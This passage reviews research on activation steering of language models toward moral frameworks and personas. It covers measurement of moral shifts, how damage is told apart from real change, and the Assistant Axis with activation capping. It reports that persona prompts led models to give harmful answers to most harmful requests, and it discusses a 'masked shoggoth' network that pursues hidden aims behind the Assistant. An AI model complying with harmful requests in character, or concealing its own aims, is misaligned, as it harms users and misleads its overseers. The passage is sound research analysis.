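Xu and Sun repeated the procedure with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between these vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5, which would make ρ between 0.50 and 0.63 for vectors of equal length. At twice their natural length, the vectors averaged a specificity of 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen. Each vector moved answers towards its own tone, so the test can detect a specific vector when there is one.

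The failure may come from the similarity of the rival views rather than their moral content, so it doesn't establish that steering can set a model's style but not its moral view. Optimism and pessimism are opposites, while Kantian and utilitarian answers both give moral reasons, often for the same decision. The large overlap between the economic and legal vectors also suggests that similarity is the cause. However, Xu and Sun only compared the directions of those two vectors and did not steer with them, so their study can't settle this.

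### Expressed reasons and actual choices

The scores measure the reasoning written in the answer. Xu and Sun state that the scores do not measure the model's internal reasoning or the verdict it reaches when the frameworks conflict. The teacher dilemma shows why they scored reasons: both frameworks recommend speaking to the student, so the choice alone would not show which one the model used. But scoring only the reasons leaves the choice in the gang-leader dilemma untested. If a utilitarian vector made the model more willing to kill the leader without adding a utilitarian argument, its measured specificity would be zero. Sauter and Schirmer's steering changed choices in an answer format that left no room for an argument.

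The Kantian score is also rather uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored some of the same answers, its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian scores. In OLMo and Qwen, steering raised the utilitarian score according to one judge and lowered it according to the other. But the judges agreed on the classification of every set of vectors that both scored in the main experiment, so the conclusion that the two vectors act alike is more secure than any claim about which way they move the answers.

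### What probes for ethical frameworks detect

Earlier work had suggested that models represent ethical frameworks separately. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality in six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, then tested each probe on the other frameworks' scenarios. If the models had only a single scale from good to bad, a probe trained on one framework should have worked about equally well on all of them. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe for deontology was right 67% of the time on virtue scenarios, but a probe for commonsense morality was right only 51% of the time on justice scenarios, which is about chance.

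Follow-up checks weakened this interpretation. The scenarios came from the ETHICS benchmark, which uses a different template for each framework. When the researchers reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' preference for option A or B but did not make their ethical answers more accurate. The probes had apparently learned, at least in part, features of the templates and the task.

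Geometrically different directions can also have similar effects. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers six moral systems in 13 open-weight models and reports that each system has its own direction, but that the directions can partly replace one another in interventions. This agrees with the result for the Kantian and utilitarian vectors and extends it to models of up to 72 billion parameters.

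### Rules, consequences and a push towards "acceptable"

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, varied the framing of moral questions independently of their correct answers. Some questions mentioned a rule and asked whether an action was acceptable in light of it. Others asked the model to consider the action's effects on the people involved. For each framing, the correct answer was "acceptable" for half the training questions and "unacceptable" for the other half. With this 2×2 design, a classifier can't use the answer to identify the framing, or the framing to identify the answer.

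Shi trained one classifier for the framing and one for the correct answer in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Qwen, positions along the framing direction correlated at 0.899 with the framing and 0.025 with the correct answer. Positions along the answer direction correlated at 0.856 with the answer and 0.022 with the framing. The other two models gave similar results. The two directions are therefore nearly independent, although these correlations come from the training examples, which were designed to balance the two factors.

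Shi claims only that the model distinguishes two ways of asking, not that the framing direction represents a moral theory. That distinction depended partly on familiar wording. On 32 newly written questions, the classifier identified the framing correctly 59.4% of the time (19 questions), while a simple keyword search was right 75.0% of the time. Random guessing would do at least as well as the classifier about one time in five. On neutral prompts, a model's position along the framing direction did not predict whether it would reason from rules or consequences.

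Steering along the framing direction changed verdicts. Shi measured the log-odds of answers such as "acceptable" and "yes" against answers such as "unacceptable" and "no". At a dose of about 0.09 in Qwen, the log-odds shifted by an average of 1.715 in either direction, compared with 0.778 and 0.640 for two random vectors. An upward shift of 1.715 would raise a 10% probability of "acceptable" to about 38%, while a shift of 0.7, roughly the average for the random vectors, would raise it to about 18%. Two random vectors are too few to show how unusual the framing direction's shift is, and an average size does not show whether the verdicts moved in the expected direction.

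Ten pairs of questions tested the direction more closely. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a medicine and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who joined the waiting list first. The rule-framed question mentions the first-come, first-served rule, which makes treating the older patient acceptable. The consequence-framed question mentions the extra years of life the child would gain, which makes treating the older patient unacceptable. Steering changed three of the ten answers to the rule-framed questions, raising accuracy from 40% to 70%. It changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed questions, so accuracy stayed at 80%.

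Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers to both the rule-framed and the consequence-framed questions. But Shi concedes that the model may have been too confident about the consequence-framed questions to change its answers. The log-odds on those questions did move towards "acceptable", by 2.61 on average. A general push combined with different starting log-odds could therefore explain the whole pattern. Also, only three of the 20 answers changed, and if those changes had fallen at random, all three would have been on rule-framed questions about 10% of the time.

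The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the effect. For rule-framed questions where "acceptable" is correct, one table gives a shift of +2.025 and another gives −1.084, apparently for the same model, layer and strength. The study is reasonable evidence that the framing direction affects verdicts, but weak evidence about which way it moves them, and even weaker evidence that it carries a preference for rules or consequences.

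### Steering where the frameworks diverge

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) intervened on smaller parts of the network. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward units, which then process each token separately. Yuan and colleagues looked for layers where the same heads carried information about both deontology and utilitarianism, but different feed-forward units processed each.

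The intervention to make a model more utilitarian recalculated the activity of units associated only with deontology as if the shared heads had contributed nothing, and left the other units unchanged. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this raised the measured utilitarian share from 62% to 84%, and the opposite intervention lowered it to 20%. Yi-1.5-6B responded similarly. In Vicuna-7B, one of the two interventions had the wrong effect, as trying to make the model more utilitarian lowered the share from 81% to 61%.

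For finer control, the researchers recorded activations under the two interventions and derived a utilitarian direction e_U and a deontological direction e_D at each of the selected layers. A user then chooses a utilitarian weight w between 0 and 1. With a = e_D − e_U and a scaling constant k, the update is

h′ = h + [ln((1 − w)/w)/k − a·h] · a/‖a‖²

Taking the product of a with both sides gives

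a·h′ = ln((1 − w)/w)/k

For w = 0.8 and k = 1, the result is −1.39 for every token in every dilemma. Unlike ordinary steering, this update sets the activation's position along the direction a to a fixed value. This makes control more precise but erases whatever the dilemma had contributed along that direction.

The control was precise. In Llama, the measured utilitarian share stayed within 5 percentage points of the requested weight at all 11 settings, whereas prompting with percentage weights missed by up to 30 points. Vicuna missed by up to 14 points even with both interventions combined. The models mostly kept their general abilities, except for Vicuna and Yi when the weight was close to fully deontological.

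The measure was narrow, however. The models gave a verdict on a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum, then a one-sentence reason starting with "From a" and the name of a framework. The researchers compared the probabilities of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" at the point where the name begins. They did not report whether the verdicts changed. They had also identified the relevant feed-forward units by their alignment with the output directions for those two tokens, so the method may have been particularly good at changing which name the model wrote.

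Two further results suggest that more than the name changed, though both have other possible explanations. In the first, human annotators found that the rest of the sentence matched the named framework in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. However, a model that has just written "utilitarianism" will tend to continue with a utilitarian reason, even if steering affected only that word. In the second, Llama chose between a principle that protects individual rights and one that maximises welfare, and its choices followed the requested weight closely. But the rights principle was always option A, so a growing preference for the letter B would have looked the same as a growing preference for welfare. The probe directions in Xu and colleagues' study produced this kind of shift in letter preference.

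### Where the studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies used different vectors. The interchangeable vectors came from comparing each framework with a neutral instruction, so they mostly captured the shared request for a framework. Shi compared rule-framed with consequence-framed questions, and Yuan and colleagues compared activations under two opposing interventions. Both contrasts are closer to the specific part, d. Xu and Sun also found that d could partly separate the frameworks when they steered strongly enough.

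The studies also measured different outcomes. If steering changed a single word, Yuan and colleagues' measure could go from 0 to 100%, but that word would earn no credit under Xu and Sun's rubric. Shi recorded verdicts but not the reasons for them. A vector could therefore change the verdict in Shi's test, or the framework the model names in Yuan and colleagues' test, without making the model's argument any more Kantian or utilitarian.

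Results still conflict on how much of a framework an intervention can deliver. Xu and Sun recovered at most 40% of prompting's selectivity before quality deteriorated too far, while Yuan and colleagues report nearly complete control and reasons that usually match the named framework. Yuan and colleagues changed several layers at once and recalculated the push for every token, which may have worked better. Xu and Sun gained little from adding vectors at three layers, but those vectors still contained the shared part. Scoring the free-text answers of Yuan and colleagues' steered models for both frameworks, without the prescribed opening, would show how much of their control remains.

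In the gang-leader dilemma, a vector for consequentialism should make the model judge killing the leader more acceptable and letting the hostages die less acceptable. If the model judged both more acceptable, the vector would probably have made it more permissive in general.

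## When is an apparent moral shift only damage to the model?

A steered model may choose to kill the gang leader more often only because it can no longer understand the dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer found that most models keep the rule before steering, so a model that begins to answer at random will break it more often. Its average then rises, which can look like a moral shift away from the rule. Dilemmas where the unsteered model usually breaks the rule are best for telling damage from a moral shift, because random answers make rule-breaking less common there.

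### Activations outside the usual range

In training, each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers produce from real text. The region these activations fill, often called the activation manifold, is only a small part of the available space. A large or badly aimed steering vector can push an activation out of this region, and later layers have not learned to process activations there.

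*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a proof that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt would produce. The result also covers vectors too weak to change a single word, so it doesn't mean that steering always does damage. Whether it does depends on how far the activation has moved.

A simple calculation shows why distance matters. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the activation and has dose η. The sum is √(1 + η²) times as long as the original activation. Llama and Qwen models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, so the original content keeps only this fraction of its former strength:

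1/√(1 + η²)

The fraction is 98% at a dose of 0.2, 71% at a dose of 1 and 45% at a dose of 2. As the dose rises, all the model's information about the gang and the hostages becomes weaker relative to the vector.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that steering often needed a dose of about 1 or more, where a dose of 1 means a vector as long as the activation. When a second model, trained for the purpose, moved the steered activations back towards their usual region, the text became more fluent for the same strength of the intended concept. This is fairly direct evidence that pushing activations out of that region causes some of the damage.

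Damage can also build up as the answer grows, because each new token depends on earlier ones generated under steering. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the intended effect levelled off as steering strength increased, while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model) became sharply worse beyond a certain point.

### What damage looks like

Repeated phrases and broken sentences are the easiest signs of damage to spot. Besides the language switching and the mismatches between reasons and choices, Sun and Zhang saw grandiose language and less variety between repeated answers at extreme steering strengths. Grandiose language need not be damage, since a model far from its default Assistant character may speak theatrically as part of the role. The loss of variety matters more for measurement, because a model that gives the same answer 60 times out of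 60 looks decisive even if damage has left it unable to give any other.

Steering can also change the length of answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when one method steered the model towards compassion at high strengths. Two other methods kept answers at or below their normal length.

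Another sign of damage is an effect that grows with steering strength and then shrinks or reverses. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model's trait ratings typically rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question declined throughout. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. If these averages include the strongest settings, they overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. The fall in relevance still suggests that, in a moral test, a model steered towards a mercenary persona might talk about war without answering the question about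 the hostages.

A moral shift that reverses as steering gets stronger doesn't prove that the model is damaged. The persona might become so extreme that it behaves differently, and the vector can stop pointing towards the trait once the activation has moved far enough. But damage is the simplest explanation when the model's choices drift back towards 50% as its text deteriorates.

### Coin flips and real shifts

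Suppose steering leaves most of a model's answers as they were but turns a share q of them into coin flips. If the model originally broke the rule with probability p, it now does so with probability

p′ = (1 − q)·p + q/2

With q = 0.3, if the model used to choose a rule-breaking option 15% of the time, that rate rises to 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 50% = 25.5%. If it used to choose the option 85% of the time, the rate falls to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5%.

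A real shift towards rule-breaking should raise both probabilities. The simplest such shift adds the same amount to the log-odds in every dilemma. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds of 15% raises them from −1.73 to −1.03, which is a probability of about 26%, almost the same as the result of the coin flips. But the same addition raises 85% to 92%.

| Rule-breaking before steering | With 30% coin flips | With a shift of 0.7 in log-odds |
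|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 66.8% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 91.9% |

An average over a typical set of dilemmas hides this difference. If a set has 90 dilemmas with a baseline of 15% and ten with a baseline of 85%, the average is 22%. Coin flips raise it to 30.4%, and the real shift raises it to 32.8%. A reader who sees only the averages would have no reason to suspect that the model was guessing in only one case.

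One high-baseline dilemma is not enough to test this. With 60 answers before steering and 60 after, the standard error of the change is about 7 percentage points, and the expected fall is only 10.5 points. Using ten such dilemmas reduces the standard error to about 2.3 points, if they all respond alike. Researchers also need to choose the high-baseline dilemmas using one set of unsteered answers and measure the baseline with another, because some dilemmas will have scored 85% by luck and their scores would fall in a second run even without steering.

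Many moral datasets contain few dilemmas of this kind, because their writers wanted following the rule to be a plausible choice, but such dilemmas are easy to write. For example, most people would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital, and a model would probably choose the same. If a vector is meant to make a model give less weight to rules but makes it more likely to keep the lunch appointment, its answers are probably random.

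A second test is to reverse the vector. If the model is damaged and answering at random, its answers to both dilemmas will move towards 50% whichever way the vector points. Sauter and Schirmer's vectors passed this test.

### Damaged answers that favour one option

Damaged answers need not be fair coin flips. If b is the probability that such an answer counts as rule-breaking, the formula becomes

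p′ = (1 − q)·p + q·b

If the damage favours one option, every dilemma moves towards b, the share of damaged answers that count as breaking the rule, instead of towards 50%. Suppose 30% of the answers turn into "A" regardless of the question, and breaking the rule is always option A, so b is 1. The rate of rule-breaking then rises from 15% to 40.5% in one dilemma and from 85% to 89.5% in another, so a high baseline no longer exposes the damage. Presenting each dilemma with its options in both orders brings b back to 0.5, and the high-baseline test works again.

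Evidence from unsteered models suggests that such a lean is common. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that multiple-choice answers that changed when the format changed leaned towards letters the model already favoured on other questions. Correcting for this preference reduced the lean, but the answers still flipped almost as often. A researcher can therefore remove a bias towards A from a steered model's results without removing the guessing behind it.

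Steering can itself bias a model toward a particular answer letter or word. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), some vectors worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, or when it was "yes" rather than "no". This happened even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the texts used to build the vectors.

Plotting each dilemma's change against its baseline helps estimate both quantities. If damage explains the whole shift, the points lie near a line with slope −q that crosses zero at b. For example, if fair coin flips replaced 30% of the model's answers, the slope would be −0.3 and the line would cross zero at 50%. An upward shift in log-odds instead gives a hump, with the largest changes in dilemmas whose baselines are near the middle of the range and no changes below zero. Real data may contain both patterns,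 so the plot is better at revealing substantial damage than at ruling out a small amount.

### Measuring preference and competence separately

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to separate a change in preference from a loss of competence. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on tests of psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts. Each question had two opposed answers with probabilities P₁ and P₂, from which they calculated

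preference = ln(P₁ / P₂)

utility = ln((P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂))

Utility falls when the model assigns less probability to the two answers and more to other output, such as gibberish. As the researchers increased the steering strength in either direction, preference at first changed in proportion and then levelled off. Utility was highest when the steering strength was close to zero and declined in both directions.

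In the gang-leader dilemma, an unsteered model might give 14.7% of its probability to killing, 83.3% to sparing and 2% to everything else. After steering, it could give 12% to killing, 28% to sparing and 60% to everything else. Killing's share of the valid answers has doubled from 15% to 30%, even though the model is slightly less likely to choose it than before. Utility, the log-odds of a valid answer, has dropped from 3.9 to −0.4, which is a sign that steering has damaged the model.

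Xu, Wu and colleagues explain their curves with a factor D that measures how well the later layers can still use the activation. D is 1 when they can use it fully and approaches 0 as steering pushes it further from the usual region. In slightly simplified notation, their formula for preference is

log-odds = (β + γα)·D + b

Here β is the strength of the model's original preference, γ is how much the vector affects that preference, α is the steering coefficient and b is a constant. If the vector is unrelated to the dilemma, γ is zero. If b is also zero and damage reduces D to 0.6, the log-odds shrink by 40%, so a probability of 15% becomes 26% and one of 85% becomes 74%.

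These numbers are nearly the same as for the coin flips, but here no answer has become a pure guess. Instead, every probability has moved toward 50%. Clear-cut items can separate the two forms of damage. A probability of 1% rises to 15.7% if 30% of answers are coin flips, but only to about 6% if all log-odds shrink by 40%.

The formula usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves. But it has many adjustable parameters, so a close fit to a smooth curve is only modest evidence that leaving the usual region causes the decline. The utility measure can also miss damage. If a model can no longer process the details about the hostages but still replies "A" or "B" every time, all its probability stays on valid answers. Its utility therefore remains high, and the damage appears as a change in preference.

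### What persona steering costs in practice

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the persona-vector method in 2025, reported one of the first harmful side effects of steering. They trained models on data that made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, then subtracted the matching persona vector while the models ran. The traits weakened, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could fall as well. Adding the vector during training instead, so that training pushed the model less towards the trait, caused little or no loss. In a preliminary test of this approach with ordinary medical data, the model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 72.4% before this training and 68.8% after the same training without the vector.

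A benchmark loss is easier to interpret as a share of guesses. If a model starts to guess on a share q of the questions, its accuracy falls by q times the difference between its normal accuracy and chance, so

q = loss / (normal accuracy − chance accuracy)

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* also steered models towards different reasoning personas in different paragraphs and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Three models improved slightly, but Phi-4-reasoning fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%, and the loss is as large as if the model had guessed on about a third of the questions (14.5/43). If a third of its moral choices had also become coin flips, a choice made 15% of the time before steering would have risen to about 27%.

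In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b towards and away from seven traits, including evil, humour and optimism, while the models wrote longer answers to ten school questions in science and English. GPT-5.2 marked the answers from 0 to 1 using the original marking guides. Steering towards humour lowered Qwen3-4B's average mark by 0.42, and steering towards evil lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 0.44. Qwen3-32B's average mark fell by at most 0.06, and none of its changes was statistically significant. Wu and Henriksson used the same α of 2 for every model without converting it to a dose, so Qwen3-32B may have been more resistant to damage or may have received a lower dose.

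A humorous answer could get a low mark because of the persona, since a joker may prefer a joke to a good explanation. But in Qwen3-4B, all seven reversed vectors also lowered the marks, and the "serious" and "factual" directions were among the most harmful. A persona effect can't explain this, because a serious, factual character should do well in a science test. The answers also contained invented evidence, contradictions and fragments of planning text, so the vectors had changed more than the tone.

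The damage depended on the task. In Qwen3-4B, steering towards the traits changed marks by an average of 0.26 on the English questions and 0.07 on the science questions. Questions that ask for interpretation leave more room for a persona to show and for an argument to become incoherent. Moral dilemmas are closer to the English questions, so a good result on the science questions is only limited evidence that steering hasn't damaged the model's moral reasoning.

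Wu and Henriksson then had the steered models mark answers instead of writing them. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness marked more harshly, and those steered towards good or optimism marked more generously. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised the average mark by 0.23. Random damage would not make marks shift in the direction that matches each trait. The same vectors can therefore impair a model's writing and still shift its evaluations in a meaningful way, so damage in one task is not enough reason to dismiss a shift in another.

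### Advice that changes character without improving

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, steered a model that was giving personal advice and sorted its replies into five personas. The Healer comforts people constructively, while the Enabler comforts them at the expense of their own judgement. The Stoic challenges people constructively, while the Doomer is merely harsh. The Technician gives neutral practical help. A judge model rated each reply's quality from 1 to 7, averaging scores for tone, understanding of the situation and truthfulness.

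Steering OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from Enabler towards Healer raised the share of Healer replies from 40% to 53%, and quality rose slightly, from 4.40 to 4.49. The researchers also trained a version of the model on human replies from Reddit. It often sounded like a Doomer, so they tried to repair it by steering it towards Stoic. This made its already poor advice worse, lowering quality from 2.91 to 2.52, and did not produce the intended persona. The share of Stoic replies fell from 13% to 10%, while Doomer replies rose from 33% to 37%.

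Comparing two other vectors is more useful for detecting damage. Kumar and colleagues wanted OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to challenge people more often when those people needed it. Without steering, the model did so in 16% of those cases. A vector built from examples of constructive challenge raised this to 39%, with quality at 4.54. A second vector captured the average difference between the original model's replies and those of a better-trained version. At its highest strength, this vector raised the figure to only 27%, and quality fell to 3.70.

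The first vector made the model challenge people more without damaging it, so damage isn't necessary for the change. If we had seen only the second vector, we might have concluded that the model challenges people more when it is partly broken. Comparing vectors would also help with moral choices, since a shift that appears with one vector at full quality is unlikely to be only a by-product of damage.

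Kumar and colleagues call these experiments exploratory. They tested the vectors partly on situations they had also used to build them, and they did not compare the results with those from random vectors that disturbed the model equally. The quality score also left out potential harm.

### Steering three attention heads

*Steering at the Source* attributes much of the incoherence to steering in the residual stream, where researchers usually add the vector. Steering there also amplifies anything in the vector that is unrelated to the persona.

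Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues looked for the components that write the persona into the stream. They calculated a persona vector for each attention head and measured how much it contributed to the persona vector of its whole attention layer. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas tested. When they switched off these heads in Qwen while a prompt asked for a persona, the persona largely disappeared, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same. Switching off random heads had no such effect on the persona.

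They then compared five places to steer. Steering harder usually strengthens the trait but reduces coherence, so they calculated the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above out of 100. For the humorous persona in Qwen, adding the vector to the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 17.8, and steering only the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the three heads was the best method in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to make it more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to make things up.

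This suggests a good test for moral choices, which the study did not include. A researcher could steer the model on the gang-leader dilemma once through the residual stream and once through the three heads, at strengths that make it sound equally like a mercenary. If the extra killings appear only with the residual stream, where coherence is worse, damage becomes a likely explanation. Another possible explanation is that steering the three heads, which mainly control style, leaves out whatever part of the persona affects decisions. The method may also be harder to apply to larger models, because the researchers found such heads in several layers of models with 12 and 30 billion parameters.

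### Which checks catch the damage

The same study shows that standard tests can easily miss this damage. As steering strength increased, answers became incoherent, but MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the one that invents facts. For a model that normally scores 70% on a test with four options, losing half a percentage point is equivalent to guessing on only about 1% of the questions. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, declined modestly and only after coherence had begun to collapse. Perplexity did not track coherence reliably either.

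MMLU scores may have stayed stable because the benchmark requires so little output. An answer can be a single letter, and in the study's main experiments the researchers steered only the answer tokens, so the model read each question without interference and had few steered tokens in which to make errors. Damage can accumulate over many more tokens in a long justification of a moral choice. A factual check is therefore informative only if it uses the same format, length and steered positions as the moral test. Otherwise, a good MMLU score is weak evidence that free-text answers to dilemmas are undamaged, and incoherent essays are weak evidence that single-letter choices are damaged.

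Clear-cut moral questions reveal damage better than difficult ones. If the unsteered model would run over a pedestrian in 1% of its answers, guessing by a damaged model raises that figure far more than a real moral shift does. This test is less reliable for malicious personas, because a model playing a murderer might run over the pedestrian on purpose. For those personas, it is safer to ask questions the character has no reason to get wrong, such as which of two people in the dilemma leads the gang.

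Unrelated yes-or-no questions serve a similar purpose. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added vectors for particular concepts to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. A vector that made the model generally agreeable or unsure of itself could have produced false reports. They therefore added the same vectors while asking other questions to which the model normally answered "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. At high strengths, the model gave incoherent answers that were neither "yes" nor "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the check on Qwen and Llama models with 20 questions and also found very little bias towards "yes". For a moral test, this check should also include questions whose normal answer is "yes", because a vector could make a model contrary instead of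 agreeable.

Coherence ratings catch broken text, but their meaning depends on the judge's instructions. Sun and Zhang told their judge that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100 and that it should not assess whether the answer was logical. This stops the judge from penalising selfish or unpleasant answers, but it may also let through a fluent answer that misreads the dilemma or gives reasons against the choice it makes.

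Damage is hardest to detect when the model misreads the scenario but still writes fluently, because neither the text nor the format looks wrong. A steered model might write a well-organised defence of killing the leader after losing track of the fact that his death would free the hostages. The most direct check is to ask the model, at the same steering strength, who is holding the hostages, what will happen if the leader lives, and which option means killing him. A model that answers these questions correctly could still fail to use the facts when it chooses. Changing a fact, for example by saying that the hostages have already escaped, would show whether the choice still depends on it.

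## How does enacting a character differ from revising a judgement?

An actor who plays a murderer has not changed his mind about murder, and we can check this by asking him for his own views after the performance. Suppose that a mercenary vector makes a model choose to kill the gang leader more often, that random vectors do not, and that the model still understands the dilemma. The model may be enacting a character (a persona effect), or it may be weighing the leader's life against the hostages' lives differently (an evaluative effect). The check we used for the actor may not work here, because the model may have no views outside the role to compare with its answers.

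Testing the model after the researcher removes the vector doesn't show whether it was enacting a character or had revised its judgement, because in both cases it returns to its usual choices in any new conversation. A revised judgement can therefore only mean that the model weighs the options differently while the vector is active.

### If the character is all there is

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator, roughly the trained network plus the procedure that draws words from it, from the characters the simulator produces. It argues that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that there is no authentic voice behind the characters, only "role-play all the way down". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, similarly compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.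 They think it makes sense to ask what the character believes and values, but are much more hesitant to ask this about the network.

If a language model has no judgements apart from those of the character it is enacting, we can study only the judgements of the character that is answering. When steering replaces the Assistant with a mercenary who thinks a killing is justified, the model would keep no separate view that the killing is wrong, so the change would be as real as any change of judgement in a language model can be.

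The practical consequences support this reading. An actor playing a murderer kills nobody, but instructions for a cyberattack are just as usable when a model gives them in character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,100 harmful requests, each with a persona likely to comply. Depending on the model, 65% to 89% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a persona. If the models kept a stable default while playing these characters, it usually didn't prevent harmful answers.

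However, the mercenary's verdict could be a genuine judgement without being a revision of the Assistant's. If a court replaces a judge and the new judge rules differently, the court's rulings have changed, but neither judge has changed her mind. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where "quasi-" leaves open whether these are real mental states. He ties each quasi-agent to the memory of one conversation rather than to the model in general. On that view, steering a conversation from its first word would seem to create a different quasi-agent, while steering that begins halfway through might change an existing one.

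The Assistant isn't one sharply defined character. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a forum post about Marks and colleagues' proposal, describes training as producing a range of possible Assistants, with the prompt and the conversation affecting which one appears. A steering vector might bring out an Assistant that is readier to kill the leader but has the same name, manner and description of itself. It would be hard to call this change a performance, and the persona effect and the evaluative effect would be nearly the same.

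### If there is a default underneath

On the opposing view, the Assistant has a special status among the characters. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, quotes Chalmers as saying that the model Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher on both the persona selection model and the Assistant Axis, objected that a model will just as readily continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy speaks. It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, and Lindsey asked what makes the Assistant different.

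According to the essay, the Assistant is a more accurate description of what the model is. A model that believes it is an AI assistant encounters the users, files and programming tools it should expect, but one that believes it is Kennedy soon finds that it can't sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and that it knows programming languages he never learned. The mercenary identity has the same problem, so it would be an unstable description on top of a better-supported one, much like a role.

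But this argument concerns facts about the model, and the essay concedes that developers can freely choose some of the Assistant's traits, which may include its moral views. The output of a programming tool can contradict the claim that a model is a soldier, but not the view that killing the leader is right.

Marks and colleagues also describe a more extreme possibility, the "masked shoggoth", in which the network has aims of its own and plays even the Assistant for its own reasons. The unsteered model's refusal to kill would then be a performance too. At the other extreme, the network has no aims and is like an operating system that runs the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's traits explain the behaviour of AI systems, so we can't safely assume either view when interpreting a steered choice.

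### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues found a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts, and the researchers averaged the activations into role vectors. In all three models, the main difference between these vectors ran from characters such as evaluators and analysts to characters such as bards and ghosts, with the Assistant close to one end. They defined the Assistant Axis as

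a = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

To test what the axis does, the researchers gave the models 50 roles, mostly professional, that a model normally adopts while still describing itself as an AI. Steering mildly away from the Assistant made the models take on these roles fully. When Qwen played an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. After mild steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

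Stronger steering often led to mystical or theatrical speech. Qwen, playing a software debugger, called itself Alex Carter under mild steering and spoke of praying to "the god of the code" under stronger steering. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, suggests that this style may be what the models' roles have in common at the extreme. A mercenary vector that also points away from the Assistant could therefore make a model act like a mercenary under mild steering and like a mystic under stronger steering.

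The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which moral view it has reached. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers later in the conversation when prompted to play the demon. Across roles, distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation.

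Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep a model close to the Assistant. Activation capping sets a minimum τ for the activation's position along the axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h′ = h − a·min(a·h − τ, 0)

Here a is rescaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the activation's position a·h is 3, the formula adds 2a, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In two of the models, capping at several layers reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with little or no loss on tests of general ability. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. In one conversation, a capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker of insider information, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

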